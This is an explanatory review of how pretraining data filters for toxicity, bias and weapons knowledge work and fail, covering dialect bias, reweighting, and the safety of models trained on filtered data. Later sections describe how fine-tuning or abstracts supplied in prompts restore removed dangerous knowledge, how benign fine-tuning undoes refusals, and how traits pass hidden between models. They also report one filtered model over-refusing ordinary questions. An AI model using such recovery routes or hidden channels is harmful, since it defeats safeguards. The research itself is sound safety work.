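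Törnberg used only 20 pairs of messages and constructed the African American English versions by rule. But *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) found a similar pattern in an existing sample of text. The false positive rate of SpanEmo, an emotion classifier, was 25% on texts with few features of the dialect and 60% on texts with many. The best models in that comparison also predicted anger and disgust too often in African American English.

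In a second experiment, Törnberg varied only the first name in 211 short self-descriptions, using 40 names for each of five ethnic groups, and asked 39 questions. The gaps were much smaller. Texts with names common among Black Americans got 1.2 points more yes answers for "aggressive" and 6.0 points fewer for "self-disciplined" than the same texts with white names. Only 116 of the 2,964 comparisons were statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. For hiring, all 19 models instead favoured Black and Arab names. Törnberg suggests that developers may have overcorrected the form of bias that auditors can test most easily. A developer who tested a filter only by swapping names could miss a large dialect bias.

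Törnberg also writes that the justifications models give for their answers when prompted rarely mention such influences, but gives no figures. Both experiments prompted the models for only a 1 or a 0.

### Whose views the labels match

Brown and colleagues asked whether a model's labels agree more often with those of some groups of people than with those of others. They had GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash label texts from four datasets for toxicity, offensiveness or politeness, using three prompts each. They then compared the resulting 75,223 labels with those of individual human annotators whose gender, education and, in three datasets, race were known.

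Brown and colleagues found little demographic bias. On a scale where 0.5 means no preference between two groups, the results ranged from 0.46 to 0.55. The models agreed more with white annotators about offensiveness and politeness, but more with non-white annotators in one of the toxicity datasets. They conclude that underrepresenting particular groups' views is not a substantial concern for this kind of labelling.

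This doesn't contradict Törnberg's result, because Brown and colleagues kept the text the same and compared the people judging it, while Törnberg changed the text. A model can agree equally often with Black and white annotators on a set of mostly standard English and still treat African American English unfairly. It can also agree with annotators because both make the same mistake. Brown and colleagues' categories are also broad. "Non-white" combines people who may disagree about a slur, and their opposing views could cancel out.

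### Measuring errors group by group

A developer can check whether a filter treats groups unequally by calculating its false positive rate separately for texts by or about each group. This requires enough harmless texts for each group. With 500 per group and a true rate of 5%, the margin of error is about two percentage points either way, so a sample of that size would reveal only large differences.

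Rates calculated in this way can still mislead if the texts for one group are harder to judge. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) gives an example using HateCheck's test sentences. GLM-5.3-Flash wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless sentences about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. But eight of the 13 wrongly flagged sentences about Black people contained slurs that members of the group use among themselves, and HateCheck includes such sentences only for some groups.

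Wang and Song therefore also used 421 sentence templates that HateCheck fills in for seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. For each template, they subtracted the average error on the other six groups from the error on the group in question:

excess error = average over templates of (error on this group − average error on the other six)

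If a model is wrong only about the version that mentions women, the template adds 1 to the total for women. If it is also wrong about three of the other six versions, the template adds 1 − 3/6, or 0.5. On this measure, GLM's excess of false positives for Black people fell to 3.6 points, with a 95% interval from 0.2 to 7.8. The original gap came largely from the reclaimed slurs. A filter that flags them still removes Black people's own speech, but the remedy is a rule about reclaimed slurs rather than a general correction for mentions of the group.

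In the same test, Tencent's Hy4 Preview missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 points more often than otherwise identical sentences about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed them 4.4 points more often. All four models in the test had a balanced accuracy above 95%, so the overall figure did not show these gaps.

The models' explanations help show what went wrong. Hy4 described "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike of an individual, but called the same sentence about trans people hate speech. Its explanations differed in this way for 22 of the 30 templates on which it missed hate against women. Adding HateCheck's definition, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, did not significantly reduce the gap, but it made Hy4 miss more hate against immigrants because the definition doesn't mention them. Giving a model a list of protected groups can therefore make it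 miss more hate against a group the list omits.

Paired texts can also test the effect of dialect, as Törnberg's do. Someone who speaks the dialect should write or check the dialect version, because a mechanical translation may be flagged for resembling a parody.

### Thresholds, exceptions and human review

If a filter flags 6% of harmless texts in African American English and 2% of other harmless texts, the developer could raise the threshold for the dialect until both rates are 2%. Changing the threshold for all texts is unlikely to equalise the rates. *How AI Fails* (2025) found that a toxicity model's false positive rate was higher for African American English at every threshold except the extremes.

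Separate thresholds leave more of the truly abusive text in the dialect in the corpus, and they require the developer to know the dialect of every document. The dialect-detection program that Deas and colleagues checked mislabels many lists of search terms and artists' names as the dialect, so these would get the lenient threshold. Separate thresholds are more practical for texts that mention a group by name, because a program can find those more reliably.

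Rewriting the prompt avoids the need to classify the author. In *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough*, Badhe and Tiwari (2026) start from a written policy and use 240 to 480 labelled examples to learn rules that supplement it. A language model drafts these rules from the policy prompt's mistakes. Exception rules define when a text is acceptable despite appearances, and violation rules define when it breaks the policy. The scoring model checks the exceptions first and cites the rule it applied. The citations can then be used to count how many errors each rule corrects and how many correct answers it spoils, so that bad rules can be revised or deleted.

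On two hate-speech datasets and one of consumer contracts, the rules raised F1, averaged over the classes, by 4.2 to 11.1 points. They lowered the false positive rate for protected subgroups by up to 24.1 points, though typical reductions were smaller, and the hate-speech results come only from short posts. Still, a few hundred labels are affordable, and the finished rules are easy to inspect.

Human reviewers can check some of the flagged documents before a developer deletes them, but choosing which ones is difficult. A common approach is to send reviewers the cases in which the model is least confident. In Wang and Song's test, this would have worked fairly well for GLM and DeepSeek but failed for MiniMax M3.1 Flash, which stated a confidence of at least 0.9 in 84% of its errors. The models' confidence in their errors also did not differ systematically between groups, so this approach would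 not have directed reviewers to the missed hate against women. A developer should instead have people check a random sample of flagged and unflagged documents for each group.

### Reweighting: the DALL·E 2 repair

OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (2022) describes a fix that changes how much the remaining data counts in training and leaves the filter as it is. DALL·E 2 generates images from written descriptions, and OpenAI had filtered violent and sexual images out of its training data. To test the filters, the company trained two versions of an earlier image model, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. Given the prompt "a ceo", the version trained on unfiltered data produced mostly images of men, and the version trained on filtered data produced almost only images of men.

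OpenAI checked the captions and found that filtering had reduced the frequency of the word "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%. It suggested that the original data may have shown women in sexual contexts more often than men, and that the classifiers may have been biased. OpenAI had also set the thresholds to catch nearly all images that violated its policy, so the filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed images did not violate the policy. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card*, for the next model, again points to sexualised images of women and to biases that the filter may have learned.

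The repair gives more weight to the kinds of images that the filter removed most. In OpenAI's example, a dataset is half cats and half dogs, and a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs. Two thirds of the remaining images then show cats. Counting every dog image twice during training restores the balance.

To avoid choosing the categories by hand, OpenAI trained a classifier to guess whether an image came from the filtered or the unfiltered dataset. Its answer determines the weight:

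weight = p(unfiltered | image) / p(filtered | image)

If the classifier gives an image a probability of 0.8 of coming from the unfiltered dataset, the image gets a weight of 0.8 / 0.2, or 4. OpenAI kept the classifier simple because a more powerful one might have learned exactly what the filter removes, rather than learning to recognise broad kinds of image. With the weights applied, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were both within about 1% of their original values.

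The method restores the proportions of the unfiltered data, including its bias, so "a ceo" should still produce mostly men. It also works only if enough good examples remain. Given C4's removal rates, each surviving document in African American English would need about 1.6 times the weight of a White-aligned one (0.938 / 0.58). But native speakers who read such texts for Deas and colleagues thought that 51% of those with features of the dialect were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Some were advertisements by companies imitating the dialect. Extra weight would teach the model more of the imitation, so correcting the filter or collecting new text from people who speak the dialect would be better.

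### When annotators disagree

All of these measurements depend on someone deciding which texts are harmless. Developers usually take the majority view of a few annotators, which can erase a minority's view almost completely. Suppose that one annotator in five speaks African American English, and that these speakers all find a text harmless while everyone else finds it offensive. If three annotators chosen at random vote on the text, the probability that the majority calls it offensive is:

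0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 90%

Majority opinion can also be biased. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* cites 2022 research in which annotators with more racist beliefs were less likely to label insults against Black people as toxic and more likely to label African American English as toxic. A filter tested against such labels would appear accurate when it repeated the annotators' prejudice.

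Asking members of the group to judge texts solves only part of the problem. The three native speakers who worked with Deas and colleagues largely agreed on whether a native speaker had written a text, with a kappa of 0.62. They agreed only slightly on whether a text was appropriate for a language model to generate (0.19), and no more than by chance on whether it reinforced a stereotype (−0.02).

These results suggest separating the question of what a text means from whether a model should learn from it. People who know a dialect, rather than annotators who don't, should decide what a text in it means. Sap and colleagues' annotators changed their labels after learning the likely dialect, so some of the original disagreement came from missing knowledge. Whether a model should learn from the text is a policy question, and informed people differ on it. A developer can record the share of annotators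 who objected, train the classifier on those shares, and state which threshold it chose and why.

The policy also determines what counts as an error. Wang and Song found 26 sentences that all four of their models got wrong according to HateCheck. Most were abuse of individuals, such as "You are human garbage", which HateCheck labels as not hateful because it targets no protected group. A developer who wants to remove all abuse would count those flags as correct.

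## What filtering by these scores does to the trained model

Developers can delete documents that score badly or have a language model rewrite them to keep the facts and remove the harmful content. They can also leave the text unchanged and tag it with a marker that never appears in safe documents. Another option is to change how much each document counts during training, as OpenAI did to repair DALL·E 2. The same scores can therefore lead to quite different models, and developers can find out how different only by training several and comparing them.

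### Removing unsafe pages and adding lessons

Maini and colleagues made such a comparison with models of 1.7 billion parameters. They kept the pages that scored 0 and had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite pages that scored 1 to 3 to add context and explanations. They turned pages that scored 4 or 5 into conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request. They also had Llama turn these conversations into articles on why the behaviour is wrong, which they call moral education.

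For tagging, the team inserted copies of a marker at random positions in unsafe text, amounting to 5% of the text's length. A model trained on this data learns to expect the marker in unsafe text. When the model writes an answer, a program can check how likely the marker is to come next after each of several possible continuations, then discard the half where it is most likely.

The team measured safety by the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model complies with. The team first trained every model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, then fine-tuned it on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, because even harmless fine-tuning can undo a model's refusals. The table shows the rates after the GSM8K fine-tuning.

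| Pretraining data | Attack success rate | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, unfiltered | 38.8% | – |
| Only pages that scored 0 | 43.8% | +5.0 |
| With rewritten pages added | 33.6% | −10.2 |
| With refusals added | 25.1% | −8.5 |
| With moral education added | 20.0% | −5.1 |
| With tags added | about 8% | about −12 |

Filtering alone made the model slightly less safe. The improvement from 38.8% to about 8% came entirely from what the team added afterwards. Maini and colleagues write that moral education brought the largest gain, but in their figures it brought the smallest. The order of the additions may have affected the size of each gain, since each addition left fewer failures for the next to correct. Part of the last drop may also come from using the marker to steer the answers rather than from anything the model learned about harm.

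When the team introduced the tags only during fine-tuning, the attack success rate was about 30%, nearly four times as high as with tags in pretraining. A developer could easily miss such differences, because all the models had very low rates immediately after safety training. The differences appeared only after the maths problems had weakened the models' refusals.

The comparison tests only the strictest filter, which keeps only pages scoring 0. Even a mild fault raises a page's score above 0, so the filter removed a lot of ordinary knowledge along with the harmful content. A filter that removed only pages scoring 4 or 5 might have done better than no filter. The five-point difference between two small models is also weak evidence that filtering does harm, though it is fair evidence that filtering alone doesn't help much.

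O'Brien and colleagues later attacked some of the same models. The filtered versions did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones, and prompts containing many examples of bad behaviour could still draw out more of it.

### Why a model may need to see toxic text

Maini and colleagues suggest that a model doesn't learn how to respond to unsafe patterns if it has never seen them. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, cite related work by Longpre and colleagues (2024) and Li and colleagues (2025), who found that models trained on less toxic text were worse at recognising toxicity. Such models generate less toxic text, but are harder to train to refuse toxic requests.

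A likely reason is that safety training shows a model relatively few harmful requests, and the model must work out what they have in common. A model that can already tell abuse from other writing should be able to do this more easily and with fewer examples.

But this argument can't apply to every kind of harm, because removing text about dangerous biology has made models safer. O'Brien and colleagues propose distinguishing propensities from knowledge. A propensity, such as rudeness or a willingness to help with a crime, requires no particular facts, and a model can pick it up from almost any large collection of text. No feasible filter could therefore keep a model from learning how people insult each other. Knowledge of how to modify a virus consists of precise facts that appear in few documents, so removing those documents can keep the model ignorant of them.

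O'Brien and colleagues present this as speculation, and nobody has tested it by filtering the same corpus both ways. It fits the results so far and exposes a weakness in the 0-to-5 scale, which puts both hate speech and instructions for harmful acts at level 5. If the distinction is right, a developer should probably delete the instructions and keep some of the hate speech with a tag or an explanation, but the score alone doesn't separate the two.

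### Anthropic's six ways to find weapons text

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which researchers tried to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons without harming the model's general abilities. They compared six ways of finding that information.

| Method | What makes it flag a document | What it runs on |
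|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned classifier | Resemblance to labelled harmful examples | A small language model |
| Prompted classifier | Violation of written rules on weapons content | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Holdout loss, fine-tuned | A model trained on weapons text predicts the document much better than an ordinary model does | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Holdout loss, prompted | The same, with weapons text supplied in the prompt instead of through training | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
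| FastText | Its words and pairs of words | A simple word-based model |
| Name matching | A high density of listed names | A text search |

The team had no labelled documents to test these on, so it had language models write some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered harmless chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test. A version of Sonnet that had not learned to refuse answered questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of weapons-related knowledge. The prompted classifier did best on these documents, with an F1 of 0.96, and the small fine-tuned classifier came second with 0.94. The team left name matching out of the comparison because the list was meant to catch only some of the harm.

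Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so the team relied mainly on the fine-tuned classifier. They tried it alone, combined with name matching, and followed by the prompted classifier. They then trained models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data, drawing the filtered data from a bigger pool so that both datasets were the same size.

With the fine-tuned classifier alone, accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so the filter removed a third of the margin over chance:

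(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 33%

The models showed no significant loss in prose, code, general knowledge or ordinary science at this threshold. Maths results varied too much between thresholds to show a clear effect. Adding name matching made no consistent difference. With the prompted classifier as a second step, filtering slightly raised the model's score on weapons questions instead of lowering it.

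Chen and colleagues offer two explanations for why the classifier that did best on the test documents made the filter worse. The first is that real web pages differ from the model-written documents. The second is that the definition of harm may be too subtle to put into a prompt, while a fine-tuned classifier can learn it from examples.

The first explanation seems particularly plausible. The harmful test documents all answered questions about weapons, while the harmless ones all answered ordinary science questions. On the web, details useful for making weapons may appear in the middle of a long article on farming or public health. Sonnet was also scoring text written by itself or a closely related model, which may have made the test easier for it than for the small classifier. A difference of 0.02 in F1 is also a poor basis for predicting which filter will work better on a different kind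 of text.

Another possible reason would apply even if the labels were perfect. If the second step works like an ordinary cascade, it reviews only the documents that the first step flagged, so it can only return some of them to the corpus. Sonnet may correctly judge that a page on growing bacteria breaks none of the rules, but the page can still help a model answer a question about biological weapons, particularly when combined with a thousand similar pages. A developer needs to know what a model will learn from a document, while F1 only measures agreement about what the document contains.

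The slight rise may be chance, since each published WMDP score is uncertain by 0.4 points. The reduction of a third is also uncertain, and if the 0.4 is a standard error, the true figure could be anywhere from about 20% to 46%. The team tried several thresholds before reporting this one, which tends to make the result look better than it is. The unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above guessing, so the experiment provides little evidence about a model that knows the subject well.

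### A blocklist alone or with a classifier

O'Brien and colleagues had more success with biology. On questions about the dangerous subject, their blocklist removed about two thirds of the model's margin over guessing, compared with a third in Anthropic's experiment. They had also made the test harder to game. Choosing the longest answer gets 46% right on the biology part of WMDP, so the team dropped multiple-choice questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, and used a second format that doesn't present the options side by side.

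Their two filtered models allow a comparison with Anthropic's second step. The models differed only in the data for the last phase of training. For one model, every document that the blocklist flagged was removed, 9.36% of the total. For the other, only the 4.96% that a fine-tuned classifier also rejected were removed, and flagged documents that the classifier had cleared replaced them. The second model scored only 0.6 points higher.

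So a second step can return many documents without bringing back much of the knowledge. This classifier was trained on documents labelled by experts, so it may have been better than a prompt at telling dangerous biology from ordinary biology. But it returned documents only in that last phase. Pretraining was ten times as long, so returning documents throughout it could have restored far more borderline biology, and the result might have been closer to Anthropic's.

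### Removing words instead of documents

Filtering whole documents is imprecise. An article on growing vegetables in water may mention salmonella once, and the filter must keep or discard the entire article. Models can also learn a surprising amount from fragments. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2, an early language model, learned some basic French from phrases quoted in English pages.

They therefore filtered individual tokens. As a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, they tried to remove medicine while preserving biology, in models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They tested two methods:

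- In loss masking, the model reads the medical tokens as context, but training never rewards it for predicting them.
- In removal, a neutral marker also replaces the medical tokens, so the model doesn't see them at all.

Because a scoring prompt that returns one number per document can't label single words, the researchers took these labels from inside another model, Gemma 2 9B. They used a tool that splits the model's internal activity into thousands of features. Claude models described each feature and picked out the medical ones, and 600 remained after a quality check. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, or if it activated one and was next to a medical token. Without the second rule, the filter might remove "catheter" and leave "insert the". The researchers then trained a classifier with 224 million parameters on these labels and ran it on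 the corpus.

Rathi and Radford compared the filters by how much compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as a filtered one. For the largest model, it would need about 1/7,000 of the filtered model's compute if the filter removed tokens, and about 1/30 if it removed documents. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams and lost little or nothing in other subjects. Removing tokens also harmed biology performance less than removing documents did, for the same loss of medical ability.

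The figure of 7,000 partly reflects the choice of test, because token filtering directly removes training on the predictions that the researchers then tested. The exams are a fairer measure, and on some of them the token-filtered models scored no lower than the document-filtered one. Still, a developer who chose the classifier with the higher F1 would have got the weaker filter, since the document classifier scored 0.94 and the token classifier 0.89. These scores aren't strictly comparable because the classifiers had different tasks.

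Models also learned which questions to refuse better after token filtering than after document filtering. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The token-filtered model refused medical questions twice as often as an unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the other questions. The document-filtered model refused other questions almost as often as medical ones.

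This result is consistent with the earlier work on toxicity. A model that has seen hardly any medical words can refuse whenever a question looks unfamiliar, but this doesn't work for toxic text, which mostly uses familiar words. The same limitation appeared within medicine, where the filtered models had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer who removed two subjects this way could not easily train the model to treat them differently.

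Token filtering is therefore promising for subjects with their own vocabulary, but much less so for prejudice. On a page that quotes abuse, it might work well to remove a slur and keep the reply to it. But the sentence about lovely neighbours who can't be trusted with money is prejudiced as a whole, so there is no single word to filter out.

### What fine-tuning and search bring back

Anyone can continue training a model whose parameters are public, so filtering the data for such a model is most valuable if the effects survive further training. O'Brien and colleagues took models trained on filtered data and fine-tuned them on 305 million tokens of papers on the removed subject. The models resisted relearning it for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models protected by methods applied after pretraining. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge,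 though it quickly undid one of those methods.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a run of ten thousand training steps costs about $50 in compute. This assumes that the attacker has the necessary skill and a suitable collection of text.

Their own experiment, in which the UK AI Security Institute took part, shows that a better classifier would help little against this attack. The team trained protein language models, which learn from the sequences of amino acids that make up proteins. The models had up to 3 billion parameters, and their training data excluded viral proteins. The team identified those proteins from a public database that records which virus each one comes from, without a scoring prompt or any judgement of content. The labels were therefore probably much more reliable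 than any prompt's.

As intended, filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and left them about as good on others, and the effect grew with model size. But fine-tuning on the removed proteins restored almost all of the lost ability. Fine-tuning the largest model took at most 24 × 10¹⁸ operations, or about $80 of computing time. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, pretraining took about 5,700 × 10¹⁸, so fine-tuning took less than half a percent as many.

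Recovery took more resources in larger models, so the resources required might become a real obstacle for much larger ones. The attacker also needs the removed data, which is public in this case. Restricting access to data on the most dangerous virus families might still work, because Maiwald and colleagues found that removing one family had little effect on what the model knew about others. This suggests that a model couldn't easily learn about the restricted families from data on related viruses.

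The effect of filtering also varied widely between virus families. At 3 billion parameters, filtering clearly reduced the model's ability to predict the effects of mutations in only one family, the retroviruses, and made almost no difference for the family that includes influenza. The team trained one model for each combination of size and filter, and it measured prediction rather than anyone's ability to cause harm. In a collaboration on models such as Evo 2, which learns from DNA, Scale AI also reports that harmful knowledge may persist after filtering and that common techniques can recover it.

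An attacker may not need to fine-tune a filtered model if the missing information can be supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and gave their models the relevant abstract with each question. The filtered models did well because they could still reason about facts in the abstracts that they had not learned in training. Filtering therefore gives little protection when a model can search the web, although a person with the same search tool could also find the papers.

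Adding circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text, made the filtered models fail even when given the abstract. But no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and abstracts together. Training on false information about the subject often improved the filtered models' test results, possibly by teaching them vocabulary that helps in guessing.

### Balanced data and biased models

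For bias, the evidence that cleaner data produces a fairer model is weaker. Udagawa and colleagues did not train a model on their balanced sentences. For gender, Görge and colleagues trained a model on their text after removing stereotypes and changing some of the men in it to women.

Görge and colleagues fine-tuned three existing models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on a small dataset of 18.7 million tokens. Many earlier researchers had compared a model before and after fine-tuning on debiased text. Görge and colleagues also included a model fine-tuned on the original text for comparison. The table shows the results for the largest model, Llama 3.1 8B.

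| Test | Best value | Before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned on original text | Fine-tuned on edited text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedditBias | 0 | −4.75 | −1.16 | −1.55 |
| BBQ | 0 | 0.112 | 0.016 | 0.077 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 0.5 | 0.641 | 0.603 | 0.625 |
| HONEST | 0 | 0.147 | 0.124 | 0.121 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 100% | 60.0% | 53.6% | 54.6% |

Fine-tuning itself, rather than debiasing the text, produced most of the improvement in bias scores. The model fine-tuned on edited text did better on all four scores than the model before fine-tuning, but the one fine-tuned on the original, biased text did even better on three of them. Fine-tuning also made the model worse at common sense. The smaller models gave similarly inconsistent results.

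The edited data did have an effect on a simpler test, in which the researchers had each model complete sentences about 20 occupations and counted the male and female words. For typically male occupations, the published scores imply that male words made up 79% of Llama 3.1 8B's gendered words before fine-tuning, 80% after fine-tuning on the original text, and 47% after fine-tuning on the edited text.

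For typically female occupations, however, female words made up 71% before fine-tuning, 60% after fine-tuning on the original text and 74% after fine-tuning on the edited text. This happened because the researchers changed men to women in the text but not women to men, so the model saw more female engineers but no additional male nurses. The smaller models overcorrected even more.

The data therefore changed the model fairly predictably, but standard benchmarks mostly did not detect the change. Those benchmarks measure different things, such as hurtful completions or a preference for one of two sentences, and their results often disagree. Görge and colleagues also point out that a small fine-tuning dataset may not be able to override what a model learned from a much larger corpus. Balancing the pretraining data might work better, but testing that would require training large models from scratch.

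### Harm that no reader can see

All these filters depend on a careful reader being able to tell whether a document is harmful. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found an exception, which they called subliminal learning. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the experiment and repeat it with open models.

A teacher model is instructed to love cats and then continues lists of random three-digit numbers. A program discards every reply that contains anything except numbers and the punctuation between them. A student model without the instruction then trains on the remaining lists. It may name the cat much more often than before when asked for its favourite animal. No rubric could detect this preference in the documents, because they contain only numbers and punctuation. If a harmful trait passed from one model to another in the same way, every document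 would deserve a score of 0.

The effect is fragile, at least in open models. Nief and colleagues found it only when they used LoRA, a common shortcut that trains a small add-on instead of all the model's parameters. It was strongest for medium-sized add-ons and disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the prompt. A student model that had learned from a teacher model that favored wolves mentioned them in 50.4% of its answers when the opening instructions matched those used in training, but in only 12.9% when there were none, compared with 8.9% before training. A preference for dolphins did not transfer, and Llama 3.1 showed no effect with any animal.

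These results make it unlikely that ordinary web pages pass on hidden traits during pretraining, where developers train all the parameters. The risk is more relevant to fine-tuning data, much of which comes from other models. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't tell whether the same limits apply there.

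Detecting such a signal requires a different kind of score. Nief and colleagues cite Schrodi and colleagues (2025), who compared the teacher's and student's predictions for each token. The effect vanished when they excluded from training the tokens on which the two disagreed. Anthropic's holdout-loss method also compares two models' predictions instead of asking one model what a text means. Chen and colleagues suggest going further with influence functions, which estimate how much each training document contributes to a particular answer. A developer could then remove documents based on their estimated effect on the model, even if they look harmless to every reader.
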